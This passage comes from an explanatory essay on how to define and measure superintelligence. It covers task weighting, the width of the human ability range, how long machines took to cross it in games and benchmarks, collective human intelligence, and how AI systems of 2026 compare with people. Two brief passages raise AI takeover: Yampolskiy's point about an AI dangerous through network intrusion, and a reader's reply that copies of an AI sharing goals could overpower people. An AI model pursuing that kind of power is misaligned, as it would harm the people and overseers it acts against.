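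SAI has some of the same problems. Someone still has to decide which tasks are important, and humans remain the standard the machine has to exceed. Measuring how fast a system learns also requires a choice of tasks, because a system might learn languages quickly and warehouse work slowly. Hendrycks and colleagues could fix the inconsistency by calling their target "human-level AI".

Goldfeder and colleagues expected the objection that they were only arguing about a word. They replied that the name of a field's goal matters, because people who believe humans are general may aim only to copy them. This is a fair criticism of any definition based only on human tasks, because a machine gets no credit for reading retinas under such a definition.

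### Two minds and three tasks

Even complete information about what two minds can do may not show which is more intelligent. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and that there are far too many goals and environments to fit on one scale. To reduce them to a single number, someone has to sort tasks into types and decide how much each type counts. Different reasonable schemes will give the same system very different scores.

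They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI is likely to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within a single domain. A strange intelligence could therefore rank neither above nor below a person overall. The Technium points out that nobody has a scientific way to rank animals such as a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence either.

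An example shows how the ranking can change. A person and a machine take three tests, each scored out of 100, in writing software, calming angry customers and finding the way around an unfamiliar building. The machine scores 90, 60 and 30, and the person scores 50, 70 and 80.

| Weight of software / customers / navigation | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 60 | 66.7 |
| 60% / 20% / 20% | 72 | 60 |
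| 20% / 20% / 60% | 48 | 72 |

The abilities of the person and the machine don't change between rows, but the machine is ahead in the second row and the person is ahead in the other two. If customers and navigation have equal weight, the machine is ahead whenever software has more than about 43 percent of the total weight.

Money is one popular way to set the weights. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a test proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI passes the test for a job if an employer would hire it without knowing it was an AI, and AI becomes "transformative" when it passes for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Caring for a sick parent at home has no weight under this scheme because nobody pays for it.

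Majumdar gives the general form of the problem. He writes an agent's overall performance as an average over tasks, which for a finite list is

G = Σ μ(τ) · Π(τ)

Here Π(τ) is the agent's score on task τ, and μ(τ) is that task's weight, where the weights sum to 1. He proves that an agent can count as AGI under one set of weights but not another. For example, it passes if all the weight is on a task it does well and fails if all the weight is on one it does badly. He therefore argues that calling a system AGI makes no definite claim without specifying the tasks, their weights, the scoring and the resources the system may use.

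He also proves that the lowest G any choice of weights can give an agent is its score on its worst task, so only an agent that does well on every task does well under all weights. In the example, the lowest G is 30 for the machine and 50 for the person.

Majumdar goes further and claims that an arbitrarily small change in the weights given to tasks can stop a system from being AGI. His proof doesn't support this. If a definition allows failure on 5 percent of tasks by weight, and a system fails none of the tasks that currently have weight, it stops being AGI only if more than 5 percent of the total weight moves to tasks it fails.

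The weights don't affect which mind ranks higher when one beats the other at everything. If the machine improves to 95, 75 and 85, it leads the person by 45, 5 and 5 points, and any weighted average of those leads is positive. But that average can be anywhere between 5 and 45 points, so whether the machine "greatly" exceeds the person may still depend on the weights.

### What remains of "virtually all domains"

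Humans can serve as a benchmark even if they aren't general. Engineers rate engines in horsepower, although horses can't do most of what engines do. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains of interest" also avoids most of the problem of how to weight different domains, because it requires a machine to outperform humans in nearly all of them rather than on average.

"Virtually all" limits how many exceptions there can be but not how large they can be, so how much of the problem it avoids depends on the exceptions. Suppose the machine scores 99 for software, 90 for customers and 78 for navigation, where it trails the person by two points. The person can have the higher weighted average only if navigation counts for more than 90 percent of the total, which few people would accept. But if the machine scores 10 for navigation, the person has the higher average even with equal weights, by 66.7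 to 66.3.

The number of exceptions also depends on how finely someone divides the domains. A machine could be better than doctors at medicine as a whole but worse at recognizing one rare rash. The rash counts as an exception if each disease is its own domain, but not if medicine is a single domain. Someone who divides tasks finely enough can probably find something that people do better than almost any machine, so the definition needs a list of domains at a stated level of detail.

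One failure does not refute a claim of superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, which allows a few exceptions. When Elon Musk claimed that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that there weren't even fully self-driving cars yet, according to the Telugu news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026). Even if LeCun was right about cars, driving is only one domain. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly warn against dismissing an AI for a mistake no human would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as proof that they lack general intelligence.

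Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any AI will outperform people in virtually all domains, because they expect people to keep some advantages as long as human and artificial minds work differently. This is a reasonable guess about minds of similar ability, but it doesn't follow from the lack of a single scale. Chess programs work very differently from human players and still beat the best of them. LeCun rejects the idea of general intelligence but expects machines to surpass people "in all domains where humans are intelligent", as quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a discussion on LessWrong. These views are consistent because a machine can outperform a specialist at everything the specialist does.

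The definition is less useful for judging how much power a machine has. Yampolskiy points out that an AI could be dangerous even if it surpassed people in only a few strategic domains. A system that could break into any computer network but couldn't calm an angry customer or find its way out of a building might never qualify as a superintelligence, however much damage it could do.

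## How wide is the human range, and how quickly do machines cross it?

A machine that improves steadily at a task overtakes the weakest people first, then the average and finally the best. How long this takes depends on how fast the machine improves and on the width of the human range, the gap in performance between the weakest people and the best. A machine could cross a narrow range before people had time to prepare, but it might take decades to cross a wide one.

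### The village idiot and Einstein

In his essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky argued that the human range is narrow. His scale of intelligence starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, then places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, and continues far beyond them to imaginary minds such as a planet-sized computer. He wrote that people picture intelligence as running from the village idiot to Einstein because they deal socially only with other people.

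Yudkowsky's reason is that all human brains share a design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ at most by small genetic "engine tweaks". He thought both their brains differed far more in design from a chimpanzee's. But the shared parts can't establish this, since mice also have a hippocampus and a cerebellum.

When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". He may have had a different measure in mind from the one used in the diagram. Einstein's brain is built much like anyone else's, but measured by discoveries in physics, he is further from the average person than the average person is from a mouse, since neither the average person nor the mouse has made any.

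Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, turned Yudkowsky's picture into a forecast in *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). He imagined an AI that gains two points a year and tracked its progress on two scales he invented.

| Mind | Everyday scale | Evolutionary scale |
|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 30 |
| Chimpanzee | 30 | 60 |
| Village idiot | 60 | 90 |
| Average human | 100 | 98 |
| Einstein | 200 | 100 |

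The AI takes 70 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein on the everyday scale, and five years on the evolutionary scale. Alexander preferred the second because evolution needed about fifty million years to get from rat-like animals to chimpanzees, only about five million more to reach humans, and no further time to produce Einstein. His reasoning assumes that steps that were quick for evolution will also be quick for engineers.

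### Grace's evidence for a wide range

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, disagreed. The group's report *The range of human intelligence* collects evidence that people differ enormously in ability. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Most of these researchers and students were probably above average already.

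However, a tenfold difference in output can come from a much smaller difference in ability. Suppose a research paper takes eight steps, and one scientist is a third better than another at each. If the advantages multiply, she is about ten times as productive, since (4/3)⁸ ≈ 10. AI Impacts also cautions that learning and other factors besides general ability may explain part of the gaps.

Grace's stronger evidence is how long machines took to cross the human range.

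| Task | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, above the best human rating | 49 years |
| Draughts | 1952, respectable amateur | 1994, world class | About 40 years |
| Go | Before 1987, beginner | 2017, beats the top-ranked player | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | 1998, beginner | About 2019, high professional | About 21 years |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | 1996, just below experts | 2016, level with experts | 20 years |
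| Sorting ImageNet photographs | 2012, untrained person | 2015, trained person | 3 years |

The dates are approximate. For the start of the chess crossing, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) relies on a graph by Moravec whose sources Grace could not find. The end date is when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, above Kasparov's 2851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov nine years earlier, but one match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player overall. Early Go programs rarely entered tournaments, so *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about their strength. The StarCraft figure comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020).

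The three-year crossing, on ImageNet, covers much less of the human range than the others. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the "beginners" were five people with a median score of 81 percent when allowed five guesses per picture. The "expert" was the better of two people who had practised on a few hundred images, and scored 94.9 percent. Nobody has made a career of classifying these pictures, so the test has no equivalent of a chess champion.

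Machines can also take a long time to cross a small part of the range. Software for detecting diabetic eye disease started just below the level of specialists, but Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, found no system that clearly matched them until 2016. Johnson described this as taking about ten years, although 2016 was twenty years after the software's starting date.

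In Go, the time machines took to cross the human range depends on where the range is taken to start. In 1997 the best program could beat an 11-year-old only with a large head start. As late as September 2015, as Alexander noted, no program had beaten a professional in an even game, yet AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Machines therefore took about two decades to reach the top from a child's level, but only about six months from below professional level.

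### Damage to a shared design

Even if all human brains have nearly the same design, an AI may not cross the human range quickly. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, compared people to a yard of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. If a car crawls because its fuel tank is broken, a mechanic can fix it in an afternoon. An inventor whose first homemade car is just as slow can't expect such quick progress, because her car, unlike the broken rocket car, doesn't already contain nearly all the design work of a fast one.

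People may differ in ability for a similar reason. Children are born with new mutations, random changes in their DNA, and the harmful ones accumulate until natural selection removes them as fast as they appear. In a simple model, each child gets U new mutations that harm the brain, and each mutation reduces a person's expected number of children by a fraction s. The average number per person, n, settles where gains and losses balance:

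U = s · n, so n = U / s

To use made-up figures, if U is 1 and s is 1 percent, the average person carries 100 harmful mutations. By chance, some people carry 80 and others 120, and those with fewer will tend to be more capable. The same variation would exist whether designing a better brain was easy or almost impossible, so we can't use the formula to learn how hard it would be.

The argument therefore removes a reason to expect a fast crossing but gives no reason to expect a slow one. It also assumes that mutations can cause large differences in intelligence, which Grace considered plausible but did not try to prove. She added that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI did not advance rapidly after passing the level of the dead. A reader objected that dead brains lack electrical activity and that this activity matters most. Grace replied that this supported her point,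 because brains that look alike can differ in important ways.

### Alexander's attempts to reconcile the two

Alexander changed his mind about his forecast after reading Grace's evidence. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), he tried to reconcile that evidence with Yudkowsky's argument. He thought mutations might explain why people vary, but not why the variation seemed so large compared with the gap between a person and a mouse.

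Another possibility was that human brains are built for other tasks and play chess very inefficiently. Alexander imagined a girl with a powerful computer that can run only the game Minecraft, so she has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. A poor chess player might likewise use almost none of the brain's power, and a master much more of it. But steering around objects is the kind of task brains evolved for, so this didn't explain why self-driving cars in 2017 seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

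Alexander also considered whether a machine in the human range might be superhuman at some parts of a task and subhuman at others. A self-driving car, for example, has faster reflexes than a person but may drive badly on ice. He found it odd that such mixtures so often averaged out within the human range. One reader suggested that people only compare humans with computers at tasks where both have a chance, and so don't hold contests against spreadsheets.

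That may explain which contests people remember, but not why chess took 49 years. Another reader pointed out that early chess programs checked every sequence of moves up to a certain depth. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking one move further takes 30 times as much computing. If computers double in speed every two years, that increase takes about ten years. So these programs improved only gradually, even though computers got exponentially faster.

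Finally, Alexander considered that the human range might be immense. He invented a "Zoological IQ" scale on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that reached 20 in five years and kept the same pace would need another 45 years to reach Einstein. He thought this explained the data very well, but found it shocking that Einstein could be further above an average person than that person is above a mouse.

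Even if the range is that wide, machines might cross it quickly. Alexander reasoned that if evolution produced such a large increase in so little time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once it reaches a certain level, and AI progress might then speed up too.

### Language models

Most of Grace's cases involve programs built for a single task, whereas language models learn many tasks at once. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that on some recent benchmarks, AI quickly went from scoring poorly to surpassing people, often experts.

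The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026) estimates when models surpassed different groups of people. It builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses test results to place models and benchmarks on one scale of ability and difficulty. The lab added groups of people to this scale as if they were models.

| Group | Estimated ability | When AI reached it |
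|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

On these estimates, models took about two and a half years to go from the level of the average person to expert level, and would take just under five to go from average to the level of the top performers. That is much faster than in chess, but still gradual. The top performers are as far above the experts as the experts are above the average person.

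The top of this scale is very uncertain because it depends on only two scores, one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad on a mathematics test and one from the top player on a geography benchmark. The strongest model in the data was GPT-5, so the projection leaves out newer models.

The results also cover only technical and scientific tests. The lab removed eight benchmarks, most designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. When it put them back, the average human ranked above the domain expert, partly because the two groups had mostly taken different tests. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) likewise finds that when AI passes experts on a bounded task, it does so quickly, but warns that a benchmark score is not the same as capability.

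### Measuring the gap in chess

Chess has an unusually good measure of the human range, the Elo rating. Players gain points when they do better than expected and lose points when they do worse. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. AI Impacts puts a beginner at 800, the highest human rating at 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014, and the best engine of July 2020 at 3558.

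| Pairing | Gap in points | Stronger side's expected score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion against beginner | 2,082 | 99.9994% | 160,000 to 1 |
| Engine against champion | 676 | 98% | 49 to 1 |

In rating points, the gap between the beginner and the champion is three times the gap between the champion and the engine. Using the beginner rating of around 1000 from Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* would barely change this. Newer engines would not make the second gap the larger one either. Even an engine rated 4000 would be only 1,118 points above Carlsen's best, and in August 2026 Friedel was still asking *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* The comparison is rough, because engines mostly play one another and their ratings are only loosely tied to human ones.

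How the two gaps compare depends on the unit. In odds, the first gap is more than 3,000 times the second, but in expected score it is only two percentage points larger. Chimpanzees don't play chess, so none of these figures can be used to test Yudkowsky's claim about them.

A rating gap also doesn't measure a difference in general intelligence. A beginner can gain hundreds of points from lessons and practice without becoming much better at anything else, and a chess engine is a narrow system. Even within one game, the size of the gap depends on the rules of the contest. If one player beats another in 60 percent of games, with no draws, the gap is 70 points. If the same players, equally skilled as before, instead play matches of 25 games and count only who wins each match, the better player wins about 85 percent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of nearly 300 points.

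### A range with no single width

Comparisons between species have the same problem. Alexander tried the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger as a ratio (fivefold against threefold), but the gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger as a difference (5 points against 2).

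Yudkowsky's claim is therefore most plausible as a claim about brain design and least plausible as a forecast. People's brains are very alike, but machines still took decades to go from beginner to champion at chess and Go. The language model results suggest that machines can now cross the human range in a few years, at least on written technical tests.

A machine also has to surpass the human range at many tasks to count as a superintelligence. AI entered the human range at chess in 1957 and left it at Go in 2017. Under a definition that required chess, Go and ImageNet, the crossing took 60 years, even though AI crossed the human range at classifying ImageNet photographs in only three.

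## Should the comparison be with one person or with people working together?

The previous section compared individuals, from the weakest to the strongest, but few human achievements are the work of one person. Einstein did not invent the algebra in his papers, and an engineer who designs jet engines could not make one alone from raw ore. Outperforming an isolated person is a fairly low standard for a machine. The standard is much higher if the person has a language, tools, colleagues and thousands of years of inherited knowledge.

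In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha also ate, but they probably prepared it wrongly, and both men died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha fed him. Burke and Wills presumably had brains as good as anyone's, but they lacked the right recipe and had no time to work it out.

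In 1998, Bostrom refused to count the scientific community as a superintelligence. But he later said, in a clip from the AI Podcast's *Nick Bostrom*, that if one thinks of that community as a mind, which he called a bit of a metaphor, it is already vastly more intelligent than any individual.

### Children and apes

People might owe their success to greater general intelligence, or mainly to a talent for learning from one another. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested these explanations by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward and judging which of two amounts was larger. Social tasks included following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do. The table shows the share of correct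 responses, first as averages and then for three individual tasks.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution someone has shown | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |

The children led the other apes only on the social tasks. If humans simply had more general intelligence than other apes, the children should have led by about as much on the physical tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that children use these skills to acquire everything else.

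The result is weaker evidence about adults. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the children matched them on the physical tasks with a quarter of the experience. The children had also been talking for about a year, and all the experimenters were human, although earlier studies with the same social tasks gave no sign that the experimenter's species mattered. Herrmann and colleagues also point out that the children did better on three tasks about hidden causes, such as the one with the noise. Humans may therefore specialize in understanding causes that nobody can see, including other people's intentions.

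### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, apply the same idea to whole societies. They argue that a society produces inventions roughly as a brain produces thoughts, and that an invention doesn't depend on a particular genius, just as a thought doesn't depend on a particular neuron. They attribute new ideas to lucky accidents, small improvements and combinations of old ideas. At least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace had both read Thomas Malthus before each arrived at natural selection. They concede that these are selected cases and that nobody has analysed a random sample of inventions.

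An earlier model of Henrich's shows why the number of people should matter. Everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most learners fall short, typically by an amount α, but their results vary by an amount that depends on β, and a few surpass the teacher. With N learners, the skill of the best person changes on average by

Δ = β(ln N + 0.577) − α

per generation, where 0.577 is a constant that comes from the assumed spread of results. Suppose α is 5 and β is 1. Each learner then has a chance of about 1 in 150 of surpassing the teacher. In a group of 200, the best skill rises by 0.9 points per generation, and in a group of 50 it falls by 0.5. The group needs about 83 learners to break even. If writing things down reduces the typical shortfall to 4, about 31 are enough.

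Muthukrishna puts the conclusion more strongly in LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), which quotes him as saying that for an innovator "it's better to be social rather than smart". The model doesn't show this, because smarter learners would presumably make fewer mistakes, which would reduce α. A small reduction in α can have as much effect as a large increase in N.

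Several kinds of evidence suggest that people achieve more in larger groups. Islands in Oceania with more people and more contact with other islands had more tools and more complex ones, although the study covered only ten societies. Larger cities produce more patents per person. In one set of American data, the number of patents rose with population to the power of 1.27, so a city twice the size of another had about 2.4 times as many. But inventive people also move to large cities, which would produce the same pattern. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem. In three sets of experiments described by Muthukrishna and Henrich, skill at complex tasks built up over successive "generations" of participants when each person could learn from more predecessors. On simple tasks, the number of predecessors may make little difference.

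The main criticism concerns prehistory. Henrich used his model to explain why the people of Tasmania seem to have lost many of their tools after rising seas cut them off from the Australian mainland. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) rejected this kind of explanation in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. According to Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), they found that the Tasmanian record contradicts the models' predictions, and that no data show modern human behaviour emerging during a period of population growth.

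Their criticism does not refute the laboratory results, but later findings are mixed too. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* calls the hypothesis highly debated and cites a suggestion that it works better for food-producing societies than for hunter-gatherers. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites studies in which music and language did not clearly evolve faster in larger populations, and theoretical work suggesting that how a population is connected matters more than its size. A definition that compares a machine with "30,000 experts" is therefore incomplete unless it also describes how well they work together.

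### Fifty thousand players against one

Researchers have looked for something like the g factor in groups. *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) reports two studies in which 699 people, in 192 groups of two to five, solved puzzles, negotiated, brainstormed and made moral decisions together. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. In the first study, the average correlation between five tasks was 0.28, and a single factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation. If the tasks had been uncorrelated, it would have accounted for about 20 percent.

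This factor did not correlate strongly with the average or highest intelligence among a group's members. It did correlate with how well members read other people's feelings, how evenly they shared the talking and how many of them were women. If these findings are right, hiring the most intelligent people is a poor way to build the most intelligent group.

Later researchers disagree about this. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found that members' own IQs accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups. Taking turns evenly and having more women in the group made no detectable difference. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed the original data along with other samples and judged the evidence for a general factor weak. Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021) then pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people and found that the factor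 was robust and depended more on how members worked together than on how skilled they were. Theirs is by far the largest dataset, but Woolley co-wrote the paper, so an independent team should repeat the analysis. None of these studies provides much evidence about a company of 30,000, since their groups were small and worked together for a few hours at most.

*A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change* cites experiments showing that small groups can outperform even their most skilled member on short tasks. But a much larger group can lose to one outstanding opponent. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess online against "The World", a team of more than 50,000 people. The team had a day to choose each move. Its members discussed the position on a forum, received advice from four strong young players and voted. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four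 months.

Yudkowsky discussed the game in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. Kasparov's opponents together had thousands of times as much brain matter as he did. Yudkowsky thought Kasparov still won because human brains can exchange ideas only through speech, which is slow and carries little information.

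Voting may be as much to blame. Suppose 101 people choose between two moves, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of picking the better one. The majority will be right 98 percent of the time. But if the position is deceptive and each person's chance falls to 40 percent, the majority will be right only 2 percent of the time. Voting therefore hurts a group in positions that typical players misjudge, which is where a world champion is strongest.

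One game is weak evidence. Kasparov had the small advantage of playing white, and he could have read his opponents' plans on their public forum. The World team could have organized itself better, for example by finding its best analyst and letting her decide. *What makes us smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) argues that good legal, political and scientific institutions can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds".

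### Chollet on minds and their surroundings

Chollet's *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the essay Yudkowsky was answering, argues that surroundings limit what any single mind can do. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technology. In these terms, Chollet thinks most of what people call human intelligence is techne.

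Chollet first argued that an individual's brain works together with a body, an upbringing and a culture, so improving the brain alone is like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory and expecting the whole factory to produce more. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned one language with fewer than 5,000 words and would never have seen writing. Even today, he said, people with extraordinary IQs do not have extraordinary power over their circumstances. Mind Matters' *The “superintelligent AI myth”* repeats two of his examples, the physicist Richard Feynman and James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who reported IQs of 126 and 124. Chollet said legions of mediocre scientists have similar IQs.

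He concluded from this that no person can build an AI greater than themselves, because that takes a civilization with its books, computers and mathematics. A superhuman AI would not be able to do it alone either. It would contribute to civilization as people do, and progress would continue at about the same pace, because each improvement would run into some other bottleneck.

Yudkowsky replied that the same argument would wrongly imply that humans could not have become far more capable than chimpanzees, since chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings. He also denied that the limits of the cleverest people show the limits of minds in general. He argued that no human could have invented the strategy of Go alone and then beaten the masters. But in 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero, starting from the rules, taught itself in three days to play far better than any human, without drawing on the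 thousands of years that people had spent on the game.

The Go example is impressive, but the program could practise without leaving the computer, and it learned who had won as soon as each game ended. A new treatment for dementia offers no such convenience, since someone has to give it to patients and wait. Yudkowsky accepted that bottlenecks exist. He disputed how tight they are, and a formula shows how much depends on this. If a share s of the work cannot go any faster and the rest goes 1,000 times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

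1 / (s + (1 − s) / 1000)

Yudkowsky guessed that running AI researchers' brains 1,000 times faster might speed up their field by a factor of 50. This implies that faster thinking can't shorten about 2 percent of the time their work takes now. If researchers instead spent 20 percent of their time waiting for experiments that couldn't be hurried, the factor would be 5. Chollet's argument is therefore strongest for work that depends on events outside the mind, and weak for work such as mathematics that is almost all thinking.

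### Intelligence and power

Organizations have authority as well as knowledge, which makes it harder to say what a machine would have to exceed. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realised that his definition made Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived, and that he had defined power rather than intelligence.

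Patel thinks power comes mostly from the trust and authority to get many people to work together, and much less from brilliant scheming. On this view, intelligence mainly benefits whole societies. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel also cites work by the economist Garett Jones, in which IQ correlates only modestly with income among individuals but strongly with national outcomes. The national correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because wealth also pays for the schooling and health care that raise test scores. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

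His objection applies to definitions that count only results, but a definition can avoid it by accounting for the starting position. Stalin achieved his goals as head of the Soviet state. Legg and Hutter's measure averages success over a huge range of environments, and in most of them he would not have led a state. A fair comparison likewise gives the person and the machine the same starting position. An AI could then be better at economic policy than any finance minister and still have less power than a town councillor, because nobody has to follow its recommendations.

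A response posted below a copy of Patel's essay argues that an AI could do without much of this authority. A human leader needs it because followers have their own aims and skills. Thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI could share the same goals, and each could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's skill with people. Shared goals would get the copies to cooperate, but they would still have to persuade or overpower everyone else.

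### The brilliant graduate

Even a machine with a position of authority might not know how to use that authority. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared a new superintelligence to an extremely bright new graduate. He imagined that it would be the best candidate for an entry-level job in journalism, politics or finance. But it would never have published a story that caused an uproar, or had to weigh a newspaper's reputation against the facts. Ord would no more appoint it chief executive of Apple than he would appoint the graduate, because it would not know the company's culture and nobody there would have had time to learn to trust it. He guessed that it would need between six months and 20 years to reach a senior level, depending on the job.

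Ord's machine would be superintelligent by a definition based on learning, such as Chollet's, because it would rise faster than any human colleague. It would not qualify under a definition based on current performance, since people with 30 years' experience would outperform it in most senior jobs.

Copying could help machines match people working together sooner. Yudkowsky points out that every new human has to start from scratch, whereas a machine can copy what it knows. If 10,000 copies each spent a month at a different firm and could combine what they learned, they would have more than 800 years of experience between them. People can also know more between them by specializing, but *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* explains that this makes knowledge easier to lose, because fewer people have each skill. Copies of a machine could avoid this trade-off because each copy could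 have all the skills.

Copies that work fast and pool what they learn still cannot learn from events that have not happened yet, according to the summary of Wiblin's interview. After a month, none of the 10,000 copies would know whether a five-year plan had worked. They could read about thousands of old plans, but Ord expects conditions with no precedent, partly because of AI. Experienced people have less of an advantage here than it may seem, since they have not lived through those conditions either.

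### Three jobs for a machine and an organization

A machine that outperforms every individual may not outperform an organization, depending on how the work can be divided. Three jobs illustrate this for a hypothetical organization of 5,000 equally able people.

The first task is to transcribe a million handwritten letters. Each letter takes a person six minutes, and the machine works 50 times as fast and takes no breaks. The second is to prove a difficult theorem. Each person who tries for a year has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, independently of the others, and the machine has a 1 in 5 chance. The third is to interpret a live speech, which only one interpreter can do at a time. The best person conveys 90 percent of the meaning, and the machine conveys 95 percent.

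| Job | One person | 5,000 people | One machine | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe the letters | 50 years | 2.5 working days | 83 days | 20 hours |
| Prove the theorem within a year | 0.1% | 99.3% | 20% | 20% to nearly 100% |
| Interpret the speech | 90% | 90% | 95% | 95% |

The single machine is better than any person at all three jobs, but it beats the organization only at interpreting, where the extra 4,999 people don't help. The letters can be divided almost perfectly among workers, so the organization's output grows in proportion to its size. The theorem can't be divided into parts, but 5,000 people can each try their own approach, and only one has to succeed.

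How much the copies help with the theorem depends on how differently they think. If they all try the same approach, as the copies of Marlow would, a hundred have the same 20 percent chance as one. If their attempts are independent, 23 copies are enough to overtake the organization. Large projects such as designing an airliner combine all three kinds of work and also require fitting the parts together. Organizations of people lose much of their time fitting parts together, and copies might gain the most there.

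An employer who wants to fill one post can reasonably compare the machine with one person. A government that wants to know whether a machine could outdo its weapons laboratories has to compare it with an organization, as Genewein and colleagues do when they require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of experts. The comparison with an organization also depends on hardware. In the example, 100 copies of the machine finish the letters before the organization does, but if there are only enough computers for ten, they take more than eight days and finish after it, although each copy is just as intelligent.

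## Do AI systems of 2026 exceed human general intelligence, and how could anyone tell?

By December 2026, the best AI systems outperform most people, and often specialists, on problems with checkable answers. They still do worse than people at some work that calls for judgement, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. Nobody has shown that any system outperforms people in every area. The best-known scores also use very different groups of people for comparison, so each score means little unless readers know who those people were.

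Some scores compare AI models only with one another. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65, but the index has no human reference score, so this result doesn't show how the model compares with people. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's newest model, for users' hardest projects. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, found it intelligent but less useful in many ways. The most detailed comparisons with people concern an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

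### Games without instructions

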